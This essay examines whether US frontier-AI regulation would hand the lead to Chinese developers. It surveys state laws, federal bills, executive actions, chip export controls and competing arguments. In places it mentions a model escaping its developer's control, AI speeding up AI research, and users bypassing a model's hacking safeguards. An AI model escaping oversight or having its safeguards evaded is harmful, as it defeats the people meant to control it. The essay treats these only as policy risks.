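# Whether uniform domestic rules on frontier AI would cede leadership to Chinese developers

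## What the rules are and what ceding the lead would mean

A common objection to regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States is that rules binding every American developer would let Chinese developers take the lead. Opponents raise it against proposals ranging from laws that make companies publish their safety plans to bills that would halt the most advanced work.

In autumn 2026, the objection that restricting AI would cede the lead to China featured in a dispute in Congress. On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that AI companies were free to slow themselves down, but that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would "lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Eight days later the progressive lawmakers Senator Bernie Sanders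 and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would impose one. In the same week President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

None of the bills has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. In late November, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) counted several rival outlines and no floor vote on any of them. The midterm elections gave Democrats both chambers from January, and the incoming committee chairs favour stronger oversight. But any bill would still need the signature of Trump, who has resisted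 broad federal rules as a threat to American competitiveness. The argument about China will probably have a large influence on the outcome in 2027.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise test, and most American drafts use compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run models. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, or elementary calculations, in training. New York has adopted it, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and so has Illinois, which also counts the compute used in later fine-tuning. Compute is easy to count but is only a proxy for danger, since a developer with a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model below the threshold. Senator Mark Warner's bill in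 the U.S. Senate (2026) instead covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health.

Some developers keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, are published so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Many of the best open-weight models come from China. A regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted model but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one from thousands of private machines. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, with or without its developer's consent. It lets a follower learn from the leader, so the gap between them depends partly on what the leader chooses to release.

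A uniform rule is a legal duty on every developer above some size in a jurisdiction. A developer that holds a model back alone risks losing customers and staff to American rivals while the field moves on without it. Under a uniform rule its domestic rivals wait too, so that risk largely disappears and the remaining competition comes from abroad, which is the subject of the China objection. This makes Johnson's position look a little odd. He said the leading American companies may slow down voluntarily, but if they all did, the lead over China would shrink exactly as it would under a law. His distinction between voluntary and legally required slowdowns makes sense only if few companies would slow down by choice. Casar, arguing the other way, said that leaving companies to make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

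### Disclosure and incident reporting

The lightest rules require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to tell the state when something goes wrong. Three states have passed such laws. California passed the first, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it later amended to bring it closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) notes that the act also creates a state office with the power to make further rules.

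Illinois went furthest. It is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
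| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a bill that would create such a law, places its heavier duties on any "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The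 developer must publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model to pose such a risk, the safeguards it would then apply, and its protections against theft of the model's weights. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses only internally.

Under these rules, the developer sets its own thresholds. No official decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The law imposes no waiting period, and the transparency report may appear on the day of release. A company does have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before it operates in the state. Beyond that, compliance takes staff time, and violations can bring fines. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts these at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

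### Pre-release testing

Testing before release delays a model, though in the United States that delay is so far voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

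Worries about the American lead shaped the order before Trump signed it. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed signing a similar policy because he feared it would weaken the country's technological edge. A May draft allowed 90 days of access, which the final text cut to 30, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

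Ten days after the signing, the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. The Commerce Department used export controls, the legal limits on selling sensitive technology abroad, to order the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone until the department reversed the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. The two models were already available, so this was not a pre-release test. But a company planning a launch may find this kind of power harder to work with than a fixed review, because it has no timetable.

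The most developed proposal for a statutory power to block is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as Illinois. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with size:

- Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations publishes a transparency report with each release and reports serious incidents.
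- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also publish a safety framework, register, and undergo a yearly audit.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain a federally licensed verifier, which assesses on a continuing basis whether their safeguards are adequate.

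A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who may suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding, and the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. Companies would not need permission for each launch, so the rule might cause no delays in an ordinary year. The bill would also stop states from adding frontier-safety duties of their own, which lost it support among some safety advocates. In September the chair of the House Energy Committee said the bill would no longer advance. Faisal describes a revised outline, released by November, that keeps outside evaluations for companies with more than $5 billion in yearly revenue and adds corrective orders where serious risks go unaddressed.

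Other members of Congress want narrower rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to run a testing programme that covers loss of control, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want a mandatory "kill switch" and a federal power to order shutdowns.

### A legislated slowdown or pause

A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the pace at which developers build new capabilities. Holding back a finished model only delays its release, since the developer can train the next one in the meantime. The Sanders–Casar bill would restrict development itself. It would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.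 After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before deployment. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that penalties could reach 20 years in prison in some cases. It gives the bill long odds and names China's continuing progress as one of the central arguments against restrictions this sweeping. The bill partly addresses that objection by directing the new department to seek international agreements on a ban, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

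### What it would mean to lose the lead

Leading in AI may mean having the best models, the most compute, or the most users, and a country can lead in one without leading in the others. Graylin and Rosenwasser think national success will depend on how widely and safely AI spreads through industry. By that measure, China is already doing well. They report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. That figure excludes everyone who uses American products directly, so it doesn't represent the whole market. Trump instead describes a race with a finish line, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A delay of a few months matters enormously if there is a finish line nearby, and much less if there is none. From here on, "the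 lead" means having better models unless stated otherwise.

A lead can also shrink without vanishing. A smaller lead is a disadvantage because it leaves less time to fix a dangerous model before a rival matches it, but "ceding" the lead usually implies losing it.

The frontier of AI could move abroad if foreign developers overtake domestic ones or if domestic developers relocate. Relocation is a common worry about the European Union's AI Act, but it would not necessarily benefit China, because a laboratory that left California could go to many other places. Moving also would not free it from every rule. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a company that moved its researchers overseas would still have to comply as long as it served New Yorkers. A ban on development is easier to escape by moving, unless it also covers the sale of models built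 elsewhere.

### The argument in four claims

Reduced to its parts, the argument that uniform American rules would cede the lead to careless rivals needs four claims to be true together:

1. The rules slow down the companies they bind.
2. The delay is longer than the lead.
3. Chinese developers can keep going in the meantime, and will.
4. Chinese developers in the lead would be less careful than American ones.

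Whether a rule would cede the lead depends heavily on the type of rule. Suppose American models are eight months ahead and Chinese developers keep a steady pace. A review that holds each finished model for one month, while training continues on the next, would cut the lead in released models to seven months and leave it there, because every later model would also be one month late. A law that halved the pace of development would take six months off the lead in a year and, if it stayed in force, eliminate the lead after sixteen months. In general, a slowdown reduces the lead by the fraction by which it cuts the pace, multiplied by its length. The review would reduce the lead further if lost revenue or diverted staff also slowed the next model. But a company that can use an unreleased model in its own research keeps much of its advantage during the wait.

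The steady Chinese pace is an assumption. Chinese developers distill American models, so their pace depends in part on American releases. The supply of chips also limits their pace, and Beijing has its own rules, including a review of public-facing AI services before launch.

The claim that the developers who moved ahead would be less careful is the one most often left unstated. "Less careful" here means doing less to prevent catastrophic misuse, theft or loss of control of a model, judged by stated measures and not by nationality. Opposition to the rules on safety grounds depends on this claim, because if those developers were just as careful, the rules would have ended the American lead without making the world more dangerous. Some opponents of regulation don't need the claim, because they see losing the lead as the harm, whatever Chinese developers would do with it.

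## The case that domestic rules would hand China the lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," and added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Five days later Speaker Johnson went beyond his better-known remarks about a moratorium, saying that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development at all, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He also said that week that losing the edge "has serious national security implications for every American family", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026).

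David Sacks, an investor, was the White House "AI czar" until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In June he warned against creating an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so every month counted, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

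The strongest version of the argument combines these remarks with points others have made. It holds that American developers are months ahead, and that a rule binding them all would use up some of that lead while Chinese developers carry on. The rule would also probably expand. If AI is about to speed up its own development, whoever is ahead then may stay ahead for good, and will have the military and political power that comes with the lead.

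### How the argument developed

The worry dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon used that worry to argue against regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if America restricted work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

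In 2021 a government commission on AI and national security, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for more research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, none of which required lighter regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 for a federal agency to license the most capable models, but also warned that regulators could slow American industry so much that China or someone else would move faster.

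Opponents then used the argument against particular laws. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, whose backers said a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

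Trump has been easier to persuade than the Senate. On 20 May 2026, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, expected the president to sign an order on AI safety as soon as the next day. The order's later postponement and the cut in the voluntary review from 90 days to 30 are the clearest case so far of the argument about China changing a rule.

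Several of these speakers gain from the argument. Transformer describes Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Trump's inauguration fund took $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others. These interests are a good reason to check the speakers' numbers, but they don't make the argument wrong, because the size of the lead and the delay a rule causes don't depend on who makes the argument.

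### A short lead

A delay threatens the lead only if it takes up much of it. A 90-day review equals a third to a half of a six-to-nine-month lead, while a 30-day review equals a ninth to a sixth. Sacks called the change from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because it let companies comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). Presumably a company can run a 30-day review alongside its own final checks. So even Sacks, who says every month counts, accepts some government testing. He also does not oppose federal legislation as such. In March he said Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026).

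In June 2025 he gave the same warning about excessive regulation but estimated that China was three to six months behind, as Alper (2025) reported in *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*. If both his estimates were right, the lead grew by about three months during a year in which California's disclosure law took effect. The estimates were offhand and much else changed that year, so they are weak evidence that light rules are harmless, but they are hard to reconcile with a lead so fragile that any regulation would end it.

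In September Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. He objected only to their asking the government for relief from antitrust law and an approval process that would override product liability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Like Johnson's, this position looks odd, because a voluntary slowdown loses as many months as a required one. Perhaps a permanent approval process worries him more than the delay, since a company can end its own slowdown in a day but can't end the process.

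### Rules that grow

The essayist Rohit Krishnan makes a general case for that worry in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He is replying to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the effect of safety rules on the race is "too small to matter". Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's premises but objects that regulations are mainly ratchets, because a sensible guardrail needs an apparatus to run it, and the apparatus then expands. He cites financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the attacks of September 2001, and the FDA. If he is right, the effects of a 30-day review include those of whatever it turns into. A review that grew to six months could use up the entire lead that Sacks described in June.

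The short American record on AI regulation is mixed. Illinois's law is heavier than California's earlier one, but New York softened its own. Trump rescinded the safety reporting rules that Biden had imposed on AI companies (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). A draft order to set up a self-regulatory body for frontier developers has stalled inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

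A defender of the ratchet claim could fairly answer that any president can undo an executive order, whereas Krishnan's examples involve statutes and permanent agencies. That makes the claim a better objection to a new department than to a reporting duty. But in two of his three examples, banks and airports, Congress and the agencies tightened the rules after a catastrophe because the earlier ones had failed. Anyone who fears heavy regulation of AI therefore has some reason to want modest rules now, if those rules make a disaster less likely. Congress can also limit in advance how far a rule can grow, as the FRONTIER Act's drafters tried to do by making its suspension orders expire.

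### If AI speeds up AI research

Losing a month or two of a lead would not normally be a disaster, but it would be much more serious if AI systems were about to take over the work of improving AI. The evidence that this is close has grown stronger in 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its latest forecast largely on an estimate from the evaluator METR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself causes about 80 percent of the acceleration. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The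 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which is the point in dispute.

A simplified example shows why a short delay could matter so much. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each make one month of progress per month, and the American is seven months ahead. At a certain level of ability, models take over the research and their developer's pace rises tenfold. The American developer reaches that level first and works at the faster pace for seven months before its rival gets there, by which time its lead has grown to 70 months of ordinary progress. If it had paused for one month before reaching that level, its lead would be 60 months. If it had paused for more than seven months, the Chinese developer would have got there first and the gap would have opened in its favour.

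The gap in calendar time stays the same throughout the example, however. Once the Chinese developer speeds up too, it is still seven months behind. A reader's comment under Krishnan's essay uses this point to dispute the idea that the first developer to reach self-improvement wins for good. The commenter argues that even a developer with a millionfold advantage in ability is only a few months ahead, and that a later one whose systems improve faster could overtake it. To make the lead permanent, the leader would have to use those months to stop everyone else, for example by buying up the world's supply of chips. That is possible, but Bessent's "nothing else matters" depends on the further assumption that it would happen.

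The argument is also much stronger against some rules than others. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would clearly delay when AI takes over the work, but a review that only holds back releases wouldn't necessarily do so.

Forecasts of this kind change a lot. In April the group brought forward its dates for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, and one forecaster's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August its forecasts barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and in November they changed sharply. Each revision pointed to earlier dates, so the self-improvement argument deserves more weight now than it did in January.

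Yet many of the people closest to the work draw the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, according to Axios. If they are right, the first country to build a self-improving system might not be able to control it, in which case being first would not be an advantage.

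### When rules do harm

Krishnan tries to work out which of these assumptions the case against rules needs. He lists five things that matter: how fast AI takes off, how hard alignment is, how many developers have the best models, how much rules slow companies down, and how soon China could catch up. Four rough settings for each would give 1,024 possible worlds. He had Anthropic's model Claude assign probabilities to them, but doesn't claim that the result is accurate. He then draws a simpler decision tree, with these outcomes:

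| Does AI improve itself? | What else is true | Effect of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The race is close and rules slow developers noticeably | "Disaster" |
| Yes | The race is close but rules add little overhead | Too small to matter |
| Yes | The American advantage is durable and model quality matters most | Time for safety work; being six months slower might be fine |
| Yes | The American advantage is durable and deployment matters most | Might not matter |
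| No | The best models decide the race and the American compute advantage holds | Almost free |
| No | The best models decide the race but China can catch up | A small but real drag |
| No | Applications decide the race and rules slow their deployment | Heavy compliance costs everywhere |
| No | Applications decide the race and rules affect only models | Fine |

Rules do harm in three of the eight outcomes and catastrophic harm in one. The catastrophic outcome requires AI to improve itself, the race to be close, and the rules to slow developers noticeably. If each condition were 70 percent likely and independent, the chance of all three would be about a third. The November forecast raises the estimated likelihood of self-improvement, but it can't show that the race is close or that a given rule would slow developers noticeably. Krishnan suspects that rules slow companies by more than their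 direct costs suggest, which would make the bad outcomes more likely, but he doesn't conclude that safety rules would lose the race. He sees value in whistleblower protections and in testing models before deployment, and thinks that most currently proposed regulations don't seem harmful enough to make the United States fall behind.

The tree has no branch for the difficulty of alignment, although it is on Krishnan's list of five, and this omission favours the opponents of regulation. Adding the branch would split the "disaster" outcome in two. Slowing down gives away a victory if alignment is easy, but if alignment is hard, it may prevent an American developer from losing control of its own system, although a Chinese developer might then lose control of one instead.

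### What a Chinese lead would cost

How much losing would matter also depends on how far AI goes. If it stays an ordinary technology, Krishnan thinks losing would leave the United States about where Europe is now, which he considers bearable. If AI becomes something like a god, "losing is forever".

Most politicians who make the argument have military power in mind. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there are to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese (Phillips, 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*). Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country fastest to integrate new technology into warfare "wins". Others worry about political influence. OpenAI has warned of "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built by the Chinese Communist Party, and Sacks has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology.

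These costs could be real even if regulation doesn't cause them. Wang was talking about how quickly armed forces adopt technology, and a disclosure law or a 30-day review does little to stop the Pentagon from using models that already exist. Cruz himself is working on a bipartisan bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Fear of China has also led to opposite policies. Under Biden, as Transformer recounts, it led to export controls on advanced chips, while under Trump it has mainly been a reason to remove rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could surpass the United States militarily if it builds powerful AI first, but he still wants the industry to slow down, with tighter controls on chips. Someone who fears a Chinese lead can try to slow China down instead of exempting American companies from regulation.

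Bessent may also be wrong about China's goals when he says "the Chinese won't pause." According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy focuses on spreading applications through the economy and never mentions superintelligence. Beijing has also made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state-led push for superintelligence would require. Krishnan doesn't find this reassuring, because the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek believes in superintelligence and the Communist Party has often redirected huge sums quickly once it saw a strategic opportunity. He seems right that China's current priorities are a poor guide to what Beijing would do if an American company came close to superintelligence.

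*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the Chinese telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicts that no American company will really slow down and says each wants the others to. If officials in Beijing agree, they have little reason to hold back their own developers, which would support Bessent's premise.

Bessent has since become somewhat more hopeful. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither measure commits China to a pause.

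## The case that domestic rules would not cost the lead

People who think the United States can regulate its AI companies without losing its lead give several reasons, not all of them compatible. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks the proposed rules would cost too little to matter, adding perhaps 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training a model. Sheehan (2026), a specialist on Chinese AI, argues in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that Beijing has imposed the world's heaviest AI rules over the past four years and Chinese companies largely caught up anyway. Graylin and Rosenwasser agree. Others think that slowing the leader would also slow the follower, and *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two to a speedboat and the water skier behind it.

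On any of these views, rules would do little or no harm to the lead. Alexander thinks it is too early to know whether the effect would even be negative, because some rules could lengthen the lead.

### Protecting the weights

A rival that steals a model's weights has the model that same day, however large the developer's lead was. Alexander points out that California's SB 53 makes large developers report how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. He says AI safety advocates have shown more interest in such measures than anyone else in politics. The bill *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would count theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, along with loss of control.

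Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China in April that the Communist Party seems to treat hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology. Arbel and Tokson think security at American AI companies is often too weak to keep out state-backed hackers.

Krishnan, in Strange Loop Canon, doubts that a legal duty to secure model weights would add much. Companies already spend a lot on security because their weights are worth billions of dollars. Better security helps the lead only if Chinese progress comes from theft, which he says "definitely does not seem to be the case" at present.

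He is probably right about the past, and Alexander names no Chinese model built from stolen weights. But the case for guarding weights is mostly about future thefts, and the stakes rise as models improve. A company also has less reason than the country to prevent a theft, because the company would lose some sales while the country might lose its lead.

The harder problem is that existing rules require so little. SB 53 requires developers to describe their security but not to meet any particular standard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law are modest and mirror what the industry already does, while the most ambitious bills failed. Such rules cost companies almost nothing, but they can't do much to protect the lead. Stronger duties would protect it better at a higher cost, though even those would not stop distillation, which works through a model's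 ordinary outputs.

Alexander's other security proposal, chip tags that let governments track where the chips are, might do more. Safety advocates want the tags mainly so that inspectors could one day enforce an international pause, but the tags would also make it much harder to smuggle American chips into China. The laws passed so far don't require them, though Alexander expects them to be among the next things safety advocates ask for.

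### Customers' trust

Another argument concerns the lead in users more than in models. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, compares AI with aviation and food. People board planes and buy groceries because they expect these to have been tested, and demand would fall if the testing stopped. Wilson cites surveys in which only 39 percent of Americans said they would trust AI at work and only 30 percent thought existing regulation was enough to make it safe.

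Some conservatives agree. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* argues that China will win if nobody uses American technology, not because it has less oversight. It calls for federal standards before Congress considers overriding state laws. Sheehan makes a similar point, calling rules that only verify companies' claims a critical step toward public confidence.

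Evidence since 2024 weakens this argument. Wilson put the share of American businesses using AI at 5 percent. In July 2026 Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that hundreds of millions of users had come to depend on commercial models. Congress had passed no testing law in the meantime. People seem willing to use a technology they say they distrust. Trust may matter more in hospitals and banks, where one serious failure could put buyers off for years, but that is a narrower claim than Wilson's.

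Graylin and Rosenwasser's best example of lost trust also has an awkward cause, the June order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and a Japanese developer offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models so that they would control their own fate.

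Training a model takes time, so the order explains the advertising better than it explains the releases. Still, foreign customers had learned that Washington could cut them off without warning, which supports the case for predictable rules. An opponent of regulation could just as easily cite it as a reason to be wary of giving the government power over releases.

### Mild rules now or harsh ones later

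Heavy rules often follow a catastrophe, as in Krishnan's examples of banks and airports. Alexander thinks even a small disaster could lead to them, for example if a faulty AI slipped malicious code into a few websites or a terrorist group used an AI-assisted weapon to make a handful of people ill. He thinks a rule that halved the chance of an early disaster and added 1 percent to training costs would probably be worth it.

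A rule that prevents accidents could help preserve the lead, even leaving aside the lives it saves. If there is a 20 percent chance in the next two years of an accident that makes Congress freeze new models for six months, the expected delay is 1.2 months. A rule that halved that chance would save 0.6 months. If it also slowed developers by 1 percent, they would lose about 0.24 months over the two years, leaving the United States with a net gain of 0.36 months. But Alexander only supposes that a rule would halve the chance. One that cut it by a tenth would save 0.12 months, for a net loss of 0.12 months. Disclosure laws would probably have an effect closer to this smaller reduction, while a test that kept a dangerous model off the market might come closer to halving the chance.

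The June order against Anthropic was a small example of officials acting bluntly without more precise tools. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the order made the two models unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Officials suspected that users could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking, but no disaster had occurred. A testing law would have given them a milder option, though they could still have used export controls.

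### Amodei's proposal

That same month, Anthropic made the most detailed attempt to combine strict domestic rules with a lead over China. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Anthropic had previously asked for little more than transparency, because Amodei thought detailed rules written before the risks took shape would miss the real dangers. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much damage a frontier model could do through hacking.

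The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York's law. They must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The main duties and powers are these:

- An independent evaluator tests each covered model for help with biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The evaluator may be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises.
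- The government may block or reverse a release if the risk is unacceptable. It may use the power only for those four risks, and the law must guard against political favouritism.
- Developers must protect their weights, hire people to try to break into their systems, and report serious incidents promptly.

Under Anthropic's plan, as the company summarizes it in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the central difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release. The paper adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including the institutions that would assess models, does not exist yet. Anthropic's plan presumably has the same problem,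 and its blocking power makes the problem worse because a shortage of evaluators would delay launches.

Amodei cares a great deal about the lead. He compares a country three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He would pair strict testing with tighter export controls to protect the lead. He credits controls on chips and chip-making equipment with much of the American lead and backs two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, that would extend them. He also wants democracies to share the supply chain with one another and deny it to adversaries.

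Tighter chip controls could make up for the time American developers lose to a review. If the review delayed American developers by one month and the controls slowed Chinese developers by a tenth, the Americans would regain that month of their lead in ten months. This depends on the controls working, and Graylin and Rosenwasser, who also want domestic testing, think the controls backfire. They argue that three years of chip restrictions pushed Chinese companies to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry. If they are right, nothing offsets the delay, and Amodei has to rely on it being short.

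Anthropic would also gain from both halves of the plan, since the testing would bind its American rivals and the controls would hold back its Chinese ones. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside the company. By then he had asked for more, including a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says a 14-day version already operates inside Anthropic. The June plan let developers keep training while a finished model waited for approval, but a speed limit would also slow the training of the next model, so it would reduce the lead more.

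### The charge of inconsistency

Alexander complains that some people who warn that safety rules would help China also want to sell it advanced chips. His main example is David Sacks, who he says was instrumental in trying to dismantle export controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts when the Trump administration resumed sales of some Nvidia chips to China, soon after publishing an AI plan with "Winning the Race" on its cover.

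Alexander bases the charge on projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add about ten times as much, and with open sales of better chips, about twice as much. The effect of a rule that adds 1 percent to training costs is small by comparison. Washington later allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, but Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing discouraged its companies from buying it, so the US has probably lost much less of its advantage than projected.

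One argument for chip sales is that China will be less eager to make its own chips if it can buy American ones. Alexander replies that China has always copied the technology it bought and can order its companies to keep developing their own. Beijing's reluctance over the H200 supports his view of China's motives, but it also makes the sales look less dangerous than he feared.

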